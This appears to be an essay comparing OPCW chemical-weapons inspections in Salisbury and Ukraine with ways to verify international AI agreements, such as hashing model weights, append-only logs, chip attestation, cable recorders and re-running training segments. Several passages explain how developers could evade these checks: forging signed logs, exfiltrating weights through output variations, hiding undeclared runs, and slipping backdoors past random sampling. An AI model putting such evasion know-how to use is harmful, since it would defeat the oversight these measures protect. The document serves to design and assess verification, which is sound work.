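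The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) states that the team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. The team collected blood from all three patients, after checking their identities against official photo documents, and took environmental samples at suspected hot spots. It kept both under full chain of custody. It also asked for portions of samples British authorities had taken earlier, to check Britain's analysis.

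Two designated laboratories analysed the blood samples and another two analysed the environmental samples, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The laboratories confirmed that all three patients had been exposed to the chemical Britain had identified, and that it was present at the sites. The OPCW gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report, which every member state, including Russia, could read.

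The blood is the best evidence because the team could link each sample to a known patient. The environmental samples are somewhat weaker, since British authorities had controlled the sites for 17 days before the team began work. The team could use the portions of samples that the British supplied to check Porton Down's chemical analysis, but not to confirm where the British had found the material.

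The agent was almost free of impurities. That suggests skilled production, but it also left chemists little to compare with a suspected source, unlike the impure sarin from Syria. That June, two more people, Dawn Sturgess and Charles Rowley, fell ill in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess died. The OPCW returned and sampled a small bottle from Rowley's home, and OPCW (2018) reports that it held the same agent at a concentration of 97–98%. The laboratories identified several impurities in the rest, which gave chemists more to compare.

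### The BZ claim

On 14 April 2018, two days after the OPCW published its Salisbury summary, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory in Spiez. According to RFE/RL, he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March and said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent that causes confusion and hallucinations. CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent* reports that he also mentioned a precursor of BZ. Lavrov said that Britain, the United States and other NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, and that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it.

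The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April that the precursor, known as 3Q, was in a quality-control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. He said it had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW team in Salisbury" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Both laboratories had correctly reported the precursor, according to his statement in Arms Control Law.

This explanation is convincing because the OPCW routinely sends a known scheduled chemical with real samples, as it did in its 2003 exercise. BZ also can't explain the patients' blood results. A nerve agent binds to the enzyme acetylcholinesterase and stops it working, whereas BZ blocks receptors on nerve cells and doesn't affect the enzyme.

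Russia did not accept the OPCW's findings. It had said beforehand that it would accept them only if its own experts took part, and on 4 April the Executive Council had voted 15 to 6, with 17 abstentions, to reject its proposal for a joint investigation. Lavrov had also argued that it was suspicious to find so much undegraded nerve agent weeks after the attack, because the agent was volatile. But Novichok agents evaporate slowly, so finding one after 17 days is not surprising. Some delegations were still raising Salisbury in November 2024, when Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, replied that he had nothing to add (OPCW (2024)).

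The episode exposed a weakness in blind testing. Suppose a laboratory receives three numbered vials and reports a nerve agent in the first, 3Q in the second and nothing in the third. The OPCW's list shows that only the first vial came from Salisbury. Someone who sees the report without the list can truthfully say that the laboratory found two chemicals, but wrongly conclude that both came from Salisbury.

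The laboratory could not correct the mistake, because it did not have the list and was bound by confidentiality. Spiez replied that only the OPCW could comment. The OPCW then had to reveal the contents of a control, and a distrustful government could object that an organisation hiding a real finding would give the same explanation. Britain's ambassador called Lavrov's disclosure a breach of the Convention, but even if he was right, that did not answer the objection.

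The OPCW could protect itself by giving two rival member states sealed copies of the list identifying the control vials before the laboratories start work. If a partial result leaked, both states could open their copies and confirm which vial was the control. The OPCW could also have said in its summary that the laboratories had received controls containing other chemicals, which would have made Lavrov's claim two days later less surprising.

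### Tear-gas grenades from Ukrainian trenches

The Ukrainian cases concern CS, a tear gas that the Convention allows police to use for riot control but forbids as a method of warfare. Ukrainian border guards reported that drones had brought CS grenades to their posts near Illinka and Mariivka, villages across the Dnieper from Russian-held territory.

The OPCW had helped Ukraine prepare. Ukraine (2024) describes sampling training for Ukrainian experts and an earlier OPCW visit that provided equipment and further training. In an October 2024 briefing, the Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) drew attention to a Ukrainian law giving OPCW teams legal immunity on such visits. The training probably improved the sampling, but it also meant the OPCW might later have to judge the work of people it had trained.

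Investigators from Ukraine's security service, the SSU, collected all the samples and later handed them to the OPCW's teams. Three reports give the results: OPCW (2024) for September 2024, OPCW (2025) for October, and the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) for February 2025.

| Incident | SSU took samples | Grenades | Nearby soil or plants | Control samples |
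|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinka, 20 September 2024 | 22 September | CS in the one collected | CS | Trace of CS in soil 10 m away, one laboratory |
| Mariivka, 2 October 2024 | 4 October | CS in the one collected | CS | Nothing in plants 20 m away |
| Illinka, 12 October 2024 | 19 October | CS in the one collected | CS | Nothing in soil 5 m away |
| Illinka, 14 October 2024 | 19 October | CS in both | Breakdown product of CS, one laboratory | Same control as for 12 October |
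| Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | 1 March | CS in one; breakdown products in a burned one, with a trace of CS from one laboratory | CS in plants; CS in soil, one laboratory | Trace of CS in soil 15 m away, one laboratory; nothing in plants |

### Custody from the trench onward

In the first case, on the afternoon of 20 September, a soldier went to check something that had fallen into a trench and found a grenade. His eyes watered and he left. His commander told the unit not to touch it. Two days later the SSU team spent 42 minutes at the trench, filming as it collected the grenade, soil from a dark splatter beside it, and soil from the trench wall as a control. The team sealed the samples and filled in a custody form for each.

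The SSU also recorded hashes for the files on its memory cards. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered a video since the SSU computed them, but they can't show that the scene in the video was genuine.

The OPCW team checked the field seals, put each sample in a second sealed package and shipped the samples to the Netherlands. It interviewed four witnesses and officials separately, with only an interpreter present, and filmed their phone messages about the grenade. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory opened the packages in front of Ukrainian observers and divided the samples between two designated laboratories. The team concluded that the SSU's methods met international standards and that custody had been maintained.

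The evidence from the October cases had more problems. One type of camera had recorded the wrong date and time, which Ukraine blamed on a battery change. The team checked those videos against others that the SSU had filmed from different angles. A soldier's photograph of the grenade at Mariivka had the date in its filename, but he had copied it to another device and the team could not verify when he took it. At Illinka, soldiers had moved three grenades under a pine tree during heavy shelling, against orders. The team compared earlier photographs with the SSU's videos and concluded that they showed the same grenades.

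The OPCW wrote in its first report that metadata, the information a camera stores with each file, identified the date and place "with certainty", but it dropped those two words from the second report. This was sensible, because a camera's clock can be wrong and anyone can edit metadata with ordinary software. Agreement between several cameras, phone messages and witnesses is stronger evidence than any one timestamp.

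In the February case, a soldier said he had intercepted a drone's video signal and recognised power lines across the river as the drone approached. His commander shot at it when it was about 30 metres away, and it burned on the ground with two grenades. The SSU missed what looked like part of a fuse beside one of the grenades, although a photograph showed it. The OPCW still judged the procedures "overall" in line with its standards. It kept the remains of the drone but did not study them further.

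### How strong the CS findings are

The evidence that the grenades had contained CS is good. Both laboratories found CS for most of the grenades, and the clean control samples from October show that it was not everywhere in the soil around the posts.

The traces in the other controls have several possible explanations. Smoke may have drifted, or the February sample may have picked up residue from October, when another grenade landed at the same post. The SSU's investigators could also have spread some CS themselves. One recalled that the team's faces burned while they packed the September samples, though the cause might only have been sweat.

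The OPCW became less careful with single-laboratory results as the visits went on. It left the trace in the September control out of its conclusion, following its usual rule that two laboratories must agree. But in its conclusions on the February case, it stated as fact that the control soil and the drone's frame contained CS, although only one laboratory had reported it in each sample. The trace on the drone could matter for attribution because it might link the drone to the grenades. Even if the result is correct, it is weak evidence, because the drone had burned beside two CS grenades and smoke could have reached the frame.

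### What the OPCW did not conclude

The OPCW stressed that the first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin of the toxic chemical" (The Moscow Times, 2024). The second report did not identify who had used the CS either, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says the first finding implicates Russia. That is a reasonable inference from the drones and the position of the posts, but the chemical analysis does not establish it.

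TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* sets out Russia's objections. Russia said that technical assistance covers only an assessment of chemicals, so the OPCW had no mandate to interview witnesses or collect videos. It noted that Ukraine alone had supplied the samples, which Russia called alleged "trophies". It also complained that the OPCW had ignored Russian evidence against Ukraine.

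The strongest objection is about the samples. Iran's staff took the swipes at Parchin, which cast doubt mainly on clean results. In Ukraine, the SSU's control of the samples casts doubt on positive results, because the SSU belongs to a country at war with the state it accuses. It could have set off captured grenades and coached the soldiers. The checks on phones and videos make such staging harder, especially across five incidents, but every witness was on the Ukrainian side.

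The objection about the mandate is weak, because without interviews and videos the OPCW would have been testing grenades of unknown origin. In November 2026, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that Russia had also asked for a visit under the same paragraph of the Convention, to investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years, and its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, hopes the visit will take place in 2027 (Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026)). Tarabrin says that some in the OPCW oppose the visit, but also that the two sides still have to agree on practical matters, including how to follow the OPCW's internal procedures (Popov (2026), in *Тарабрин заявил, что Россия ожидает визит специалистов ОЗХО в 2027 году*).

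The visits can't confirm the overall scale of chemical use in the war. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council in March that it had documented more than 12,500 incidents, and by November its count had passed 14,000, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The three reports cover five incidents, all at border guard posts in one district, and Ukraine chose which incidents to submit.

### Ukraine's own attribution, November 2026

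In July 2025, Ukraine asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent mechanism that would identify those responsible (Ukraine, 2025). Another route already existed under a 2018 decision, which says the OPCW can give technical expertise to a member that is itself trying to identify who used chemical weapons on its territory (OPCW, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3*, 2026).

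Ukraine investigated the Illinka incident of September 2024 with the OPCW's help and blamed Russian forces (Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). The OPCW published the results at Ukraine's request (Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026).

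Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the 79-page report. The OPCW's statement supports the custody of the evidence, but it is not an OPCW finding that Russian troops were responsible. Tarabrin replied that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. A hash of a saved copy could not settle that dispute because it would not show who wrote the post. An independent archive's copy of the channel, made before it closed, would be better evidence.

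### What Russia could check

Russia had no access to the chain of custody in either case. Britain refused to give it samples from Salisbury, and the OPCW's reports on Ukraine mention Ukrainian observers but no Russian ones. Russia could read the classified Salisbury report. The Ukraine reports are public, including their lists of documents and the results for each sample.

Britain had stronger reasons than Ukraine to withhold samples, since it was investigating an attempted murder and the material was a nearly pure nerve agent. CS is an ordinary police chemical, so sharing it would endanger nobody. The OPCW could keep a sealed portion of each Ukrainian sample for testing by a designated laboratory that both sides accept, perhaps in China. That would answer any complaint about the laboratories, but not the one about the SSU, because the same investigators would have supplied every portion.

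In both cases the accusing state also attributed responsibility, using evidence beyond the samples. British prosecutors charged three Russians over Salisbury, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

Russia could test part of Ukraine's accusation against its own records. The first five grenades carried Cyrillic markings, followed by either 862-1-24 or 862-2-24. If these are Russian lot numbers, Russian military records should show which units received the grenades. Dated records showing that Ukraine had captured those lots before September 2024 would support Russia's suggestion that the grenades were trophies. Records showing that a unit across the river had received and used them would support Ukraine's account.

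## Keeping model weights, training logs and audit files provably unaltered

Ukraine's investigators recorded hashes of their videos, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors checking an agreement on AI would rely on such methods much more, because most of their evidence would be files. No such agreement exists yet, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for one.

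Suppose states agreed that nobody may widely deploy a powerful model until it has passed tests of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need the model's weights, or a hash of them, to check that the deployed model is the one that passed. They might also want checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and logs of the data, code and settings. Records from the chips and electricity meters would help show whether the developer had also trained something else. The audit files would hold the test questions, answers and scores. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the verification work is the same for any rule, because inspectors must always identify which models, data and code a developer used.

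### How a file differs from a swipe

Copies of a file are identical, unlike two swipe cloths from the same spot, which may carry different particles. If two laboratories disagree about a file, random variation in sampling therefore can't be the reason. Giving ten governments a copy of digital evidence costs almost nothing, and unlike sarin, the copies do not decay, provided that someone replaces failing disks.

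A forged digital record, however, leaves no physical trace. Someone who opens a sealed jar may scratch the seal, and someone who fakes Syrian sarin has to imitate its impurities. But the dates stored with a log file are as easy to edit as its contents. Experts who have only the file may find inconsistencies, but a careful forger can avoid them.

Perfect copying also makes developers unwilling to hand over weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, whereas a contaminated soil sample does not enable the OPCW to make sarin. The developer could instead keep the file and give inspectors its hash. Leaving a soil sample with the inspected party would be poor custody, but this is acceptable for a file because inspectors who registered the hash at the start can detect any later change, even if the developer has held the file alone for years.

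### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. If a developer changes one weight out of a trillion, the new hash looks completely different. A forger using trial and error would need about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number, to find a second file with the same hash.

Harmless changes also alter the hash. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and the converted model behaves almost identically but has an unrelated hash. A mismatch therefore justifies further questions but does not prove cheating. Developers could avoid many disputes over mismatches by registering every version they use, along with the program that converts one into another.

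A hash can also reveal the contents of a short record. If a test report contains only "pass" or "fail", an inspector can hash both words and see which one matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for chatbot replies sent one word fragment at a time, since there are typically only about 200,000 possible fragments. It recommends hashing longer pieces of text. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it also works, if the developer keeps the number secret until inspectors ask for the record.

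Digital signatures link a file to whoever signed it, using a secret key and a public key, as in the IAEA's new electronic seal. The two sides could instead share one secret key, but then either could forge a record and blame the other. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public keys for monitoring by many states. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares both methods for data that test-ban inspectors collect on tablets.

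Signers can set their own clocks, so a signature does not show when it was made. A trusted timestamp service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the file existed by then. A developer accused in June could write a clean training log, date it January and sign it with a genuine key, but could not obtain a January timestamp without the service's help. To show that the file is no older than claimed, inspectors can issue an unpredictable number each morning and require the developer to include it in that day's records.

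### A log that several parties can check

Even with timestamps, a developer could register two versions of a record and later produce whichever suits it. An append-only log makes this harder because it puts all the records in one sequence, and nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. Public logs of this kind already record the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines how these logs work.

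Suppose a developer's training log has 1,048,576 (2^20) entries. A computer hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains. The inspectors keep this "root", which is 32 bytes long and depends on every entry in the log.

Months later, the inspectors ask for entry 700,000. The developer supplies the entry and 20 other hashes, one for each round. The inspectors hash the entry, join the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hash the pair, and continue until they have used all 20. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log. The proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, whereas the whole log would be about a gigabyte at 1,000 bytes per entry. The developer can prove that the entry was in the log without revealing anything readable about the other entries.

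If the developer had altered entry 700,000 in the meantime, its hash and all 20 hashes above it, including the root, would have changed. The developer can still add entries. If the log grows to two million entries, at most 22 hashes are enough to prove that the first 1,048,576 are unchanged.

The weak point is the log's operator, who could show one root to the United States and another to China. Each government would receive valid proofs for its own version. Laurie and colleagues warn that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Under an AI agreement, rival governments and an international agency could each keep every root and regularly compare their copies. Two different roots signed by the operator for a log of the same length would prove that the operator had cheated. If someone broke the signature method years later, each party could still rely on the roots in its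 own archive.

None of this shows that the log is complete. A training run that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the tree.

### Unchanged does not mean true

All these tools show that a file hasn't changed since someone registered it, but not that it was true at the time. A developer could write a false log, then hash, sign, timestamp and register it within a minute, and it would pass every later check, like soil that someone contaminated before inspectors sealed it.

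In nuclear inspections, the IAEA protects images from its newer cameras with three layers of cryptography and keeps the electronics in a tamper-indicating housing. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that a signing camera cannot detect a photograph of the room placed in front of its lens. The camera would sign its image of the photograph, and the signature would be valid. They propose shining spots of light into the room in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the same pattern appears in the images. They built a simple version with lights of four colours. Several cameras can also watch one another.

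Nuclear test monitoring combines signed data with checks on its content. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked equipment with intrusion switches and signatures on the data. The data centre does not use data to detect events if its signature fails verification. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. This guards against false signals fed into a properly sealed sensor, since a real explosion of any significant size should register at several stations.

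Inspectors can make a similar comparison with a training log. If the log describes a small job that lasted a week, but electricity meters show the chips running near full power for a month, the log is false or incomplete. Registering the log early makes this test stronger because the developer has to commit to one account before knowing which other evidence inspectors will obtain.

### Recording evidence where it arises

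The best way to make a false record difficult is to capture the data before the developer has a chance to change it. The main proposals differ in what inspectors have to trust:

| Measure | What it can show | What inspectors must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by chips | Which software a genuine chip loaded | The chip maker's keys, and that nobody has tampered with the server | On sale, but not secure against a state that owns the machines |
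| Recorders on network cables | What entered and left a data centre | That no other connection exists | Design only |
| Inspectors present at capture | Which file was on a particular machine | Their own equipment, and that the machine is really in use | Available wherever the host agrees |

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip or secure device about what software or data it is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how it works on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. NVIDIA builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures its own state, creates a new signing key from those measurements and signs the new key with the identity key. A remote inspector can then verify that the statement came from a real NVIDIA chip in its protected mode.

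*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that confidential computing still needed research before governments could rely on it, partly because it did not yet work across several chips. That limit has since eased. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes protection that covers several linked chips and the connections between them, although the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

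An attestation report covers the software that a machine loaded at launch. To cover a whole training run, that software would have to hash the data and the resulting weights, and the chip would have to sign the hashes. Baker and colleagues call such signed records workload certificates and say that an open-source version with limited functions already exists. They suggest that chips could block any software that does not issue certificates from starting, so that a developer could not leave one out. This would address missing entries, which a hash tree cannot reveal.

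Attestation depends on trusting the chip maker, which is a serious problem between rivals. China would have to believe that NVIDIA, an American company, had not given the US government a key for signing false reports. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that attestation does not show where a machine is. A genuine report could come from a different building than inspectors think.

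The other problem is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025 in which someone places a small device between a server's memory and its socket and extracts secrets. The attacks work because the same data at the same memory address always has the same encrypted form. Changing that would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic in 2026. *πCreds* (2026) states that attestation is worthless once an attacker has the signing key, and that chip makers do not claim their chips resist physical attacks. A cloud customer may accept this risk because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. Under a treaty, however, the state under suspicion may control the building, so attestation would need physical seals and cameras around the servers.

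Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million weak chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That cost is one reason for interest in separate recorders, which inspectors could add to existing data centres.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a recorder for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes, while the developer stored the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the matching data. If the developer had misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. For one false record in a million, the chance would be only 0.3%, so random checks could easily miss a single important false record.

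The design's main advantage is that it works without a processor that both sides trust. Glass splitters divide the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the developer receives the same signal as the inspectors and can check that only hashes are leaving. When the recorder needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

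Storage would be affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 word fragments a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 200 million gigabytes of hashes a year and 1,260 million gigabytes of stored traffic. The disks for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

But nobody has built the recorder yet, and a developer could smuggle data past it by hiding information in the slight variations that can occur in a model's answers from run to run. In the worst case, a developer could send out 40 megabits a second this way from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. The recorder also wouldn't detect a secret training run that stays inside the building, and a hidden cable or radio link would bypass it. Baker and colleagues discuss placing recorders between the chips, which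 would reveal more, but the strongest versions would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips.

On-site inspections depend less on new technology than technical verification methods do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into chips.

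To check a deployed model, inspectors could choose a server at random from those answering customers, use their own device to compute the hash of its weights, and compare that with the hash of the model that passed the safety tests. Watching an employee compute the hash would not be enough, because a computer under the developer's control can display any hash. The developer would reasonably fear that the inspectors' device might copy the weights, so both sides would have to examine it beforehand, as hosts do with OPCW equipment, and limit its output to the 32 bytes of the hash. The result would be good evidence of which model was on the server that day, but it would not show how the developer had trained it.

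### AIBoMGen: a platform that keeps its own records

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) deals with origin by keeping the developer away from the machine that trains the model. The name refers to an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a model. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated software container, then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and whether a given model or dataset matches the record.

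Making the record adds very little time. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, training took between 13 and 231 seconds, depending on how many times the model went through the data. Making the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, which was about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. These models were tiny, and larger files take longer to hash. But at one gigabyte a second, a computer could hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, which is negligible in a training run that lasts months.

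The bigger obstacle is trust, because one key signs every record. Anyone who controls the platform or steals the key can produce correctly signed records for a training run that never happened. The prototype does not use secure hardware, so an attacker who broke out of the container could also falsify the record. The platform also can't detect whether a dataset is biased or deliberately poisoned, and would record the hash of bad data as usual.

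Other systems rely more on hardware. AICert uses a computer's security chip to link the settings, data and final weights, although Vandendriessche and colleagues say it reveals little about what happens during the training run. Users of such systems must trust the chip maker instead of the platform's operator.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. That might work within one country, at least for ordinary models, but the prototype accepts only a few standard types of training job, and leading developers write their own training code. The United States and China are unlikely to train their best models on each other's computers, and a shared training platform would have to be as large as a leading company's data centre. A shared platform for safety tests would be more realistic because tests need far less computing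 than training.

### Standards that already exist

Companies have begun to sign models for commercial reasons. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The format lists the hash of every file in a package, which can include weights, settings and datasets, and a single signature covers the whole list. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also adopted the format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how companies can introduce signatures in stages.

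Other standards cover the surrounding records. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, and AIBoMGen uses CycloneDX. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for registering signed statements in public logs. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* lets a surveillance camera sign footage as it records, so a court or insurer can check each frame.

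An inspectorate could adopt most of these formats unchanged. But the model-signing standards are designed for a customer who trusts the publisher and worries about tampering in transit, whereas an inspector suspects the publisher itself. A developer's signature on a false training log would still be valid, though it would stop the developer from later denying that the log was its own. The countersigned list at an OPCW inspection serves much the same purpose.

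### Keeping the file as well as its hash

A registered hash is little use if the developer deletes the file, because nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Developers may have good reasons to delete some records. Users' questions to a model can include medical details or state secrets, and some companies promise certain customers not to keep their questions. Storage cost is not a good reason, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this data costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

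They suggest keeping sensitive records for only a few days or letting large customers store their own. Inspectors could also choose a random sample of the hashes without seeing the records themselves, and the developer would then have to keep only the records in that sample. This last option protects privacy best, but the inspectors must choose after the developer has registered the hashes, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could keep incriminating records out of the sample.

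An agreement would also have to specify what happens when a developer cannot produce a file. Disks fail, so a single missing record proves little, but developers could make accidental loss very unlikely by keeping encrypted copies in several places. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a developer would be better off losing an incriminating file than handing it over.

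## Independent checking of AI training records

A training log can match its registered hash and still describe training that never took place. To check whether the log is true, inspectors need a counterpart to the laboratory that analyzes samples in nuclear and chemical inspections. The main candidate is a cluster of AI chips on which a checker repeats small parts of the training and compares the results with the developer's files.

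The checker works from a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints that the developer says produced the model. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each using a batch of data. The developer saves checkpoints periodically, and the training between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment. To check segment 412, the checker loads checkpoint 411, trains the model on the batches listed in the transcript, in the same order, and sees whether the resulting weights are close to checkpoint 412. If the developer used other data or invented the checkpoint, the weights should not be close.

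*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates error by dividing the gap between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. If the weights moved 100 units and ended 2 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 2%. If the developer skipped the training and saved the same checkpoint twice, the error is 100%.

### From ownership disputes to treaties

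The idea comes from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. The owner can produce a transcript of the training run, while a thief has only the final weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the method to check whether developers follow rules on training. This is harder because a developer who breaks a rule knows the true transcript and may spend more on a fake than the original run cost.

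In Shavit's design, at random moments, each chip records a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer must then produce a transcript of training that leads to those weights. A developer could try to cheat by claiming that the hashed weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. To prevent this, Shavit would make developers use a public formula to generate their starting weights from a short number, so that the checker can generate them again.

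Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested such checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. They also computed the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. If a developer later swaps a single document, the new hash gives a completely different order, which does not match the checkpoints.

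They also found a test that doesn't require re-running any training. A model performs slightly better on data it has just been trained on than on other data, and this advantage fades as training continues. The checker can therefore measure the advantage at each checkpoint, using a sample of the data from that checkpoint's segment. With a 1% sample, this test and the check on data order together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

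| False transcript | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memory of the data from their own segments |
| Undeclared data added to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by re-running |
| Declared data left out | Too little memory of the segment's data |

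The memory test can't detect undeclared data, because the checker doesn't know which data to ask about. Re-running did detect it, even when the addition was only 5% of a segment. But the checker has to pick the right segment, and a modest addition to a few segments may not show up in the weight changes. Choi and colleagues also warn that their method can't spot backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *PoTS* (2025) proposes checking training steps to detect them.

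Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the data does not exist at the start and the developer can't fix its order in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Governments may therefore most want to check this stage, which the ordering defence does not cover. A developer could save every attempt and its score for a later re-run, but the checker would also have to confirm that the model made those attempts.

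Newer work has not closed these gaps. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem. SciCheck's models had at most about 500,000 weights, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs forged specifically to pass a re-run.

### How many segments to check

If 1% of a transcript's 10,000 segments are false, checking one segment at random has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 such checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checker has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

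The number of checks depends on the share of false segments and hardly on the length of the run. Re-running 300 segments out of 10,000 takes 3% as much compute as the training. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments, re-running 300 takes only 0.3%. But the developer must then store ten times as many checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

Random checks can easily miss rare cheating in training records, just as they would in recorded network traffic. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, perhaps one that plants a backdoor, 300 random checks would miss it 97% of the time.

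Nguyen and colleagues compared this kind of formula with experiments. They faked the last 10% of each training run and checked ten segments per run. The formula predicts that at most 35% of the fakes will pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. Most of the excess came from chance in which segments were drawn.

As with stored records, the checker should draw the segments only after the developer has registered the whole run, but the developer then has to keep every checkpoint until the end. To save space, the checker could draw some segments after each stage and let the developer delete the rest. But if the total is fixed at 300, a developer who has already seen 300 draws knows that no later segment will be checked and can cheat safely. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment with the same independent probability, 3% in this example, so that past draws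 don't help the developer predict future ones.

Each segment must also start with exactly the weights that ended the one before. Otherwise, a developer could register genuine segments from one run and hand over the final model from another. The checker can confirm the match with little computation by comparing hashes.

### Runs that nobody declared

A developer could train a permitted model honestly and secretly train a forbidden one on other chips. The permitted model's transcript would contain no false segments, so no number of checks on it would reveal the forbidden one. Inspectors had the same problem in Syria, where analyzing samples from the places they knew about could not have led them to the hidden reactor fuel.

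One way to look for such a run is to account for every chip's time. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, let checkers confirm the entries, and then show that too little time is left over for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days in 100 days. If confirmed work accounts for 950,000 of these, the remaining 50,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 200,000, but enough for one that needs 40,000. Honest operators also lose chip time to faults and idling, so some of the gap will always have an innocent explanation.

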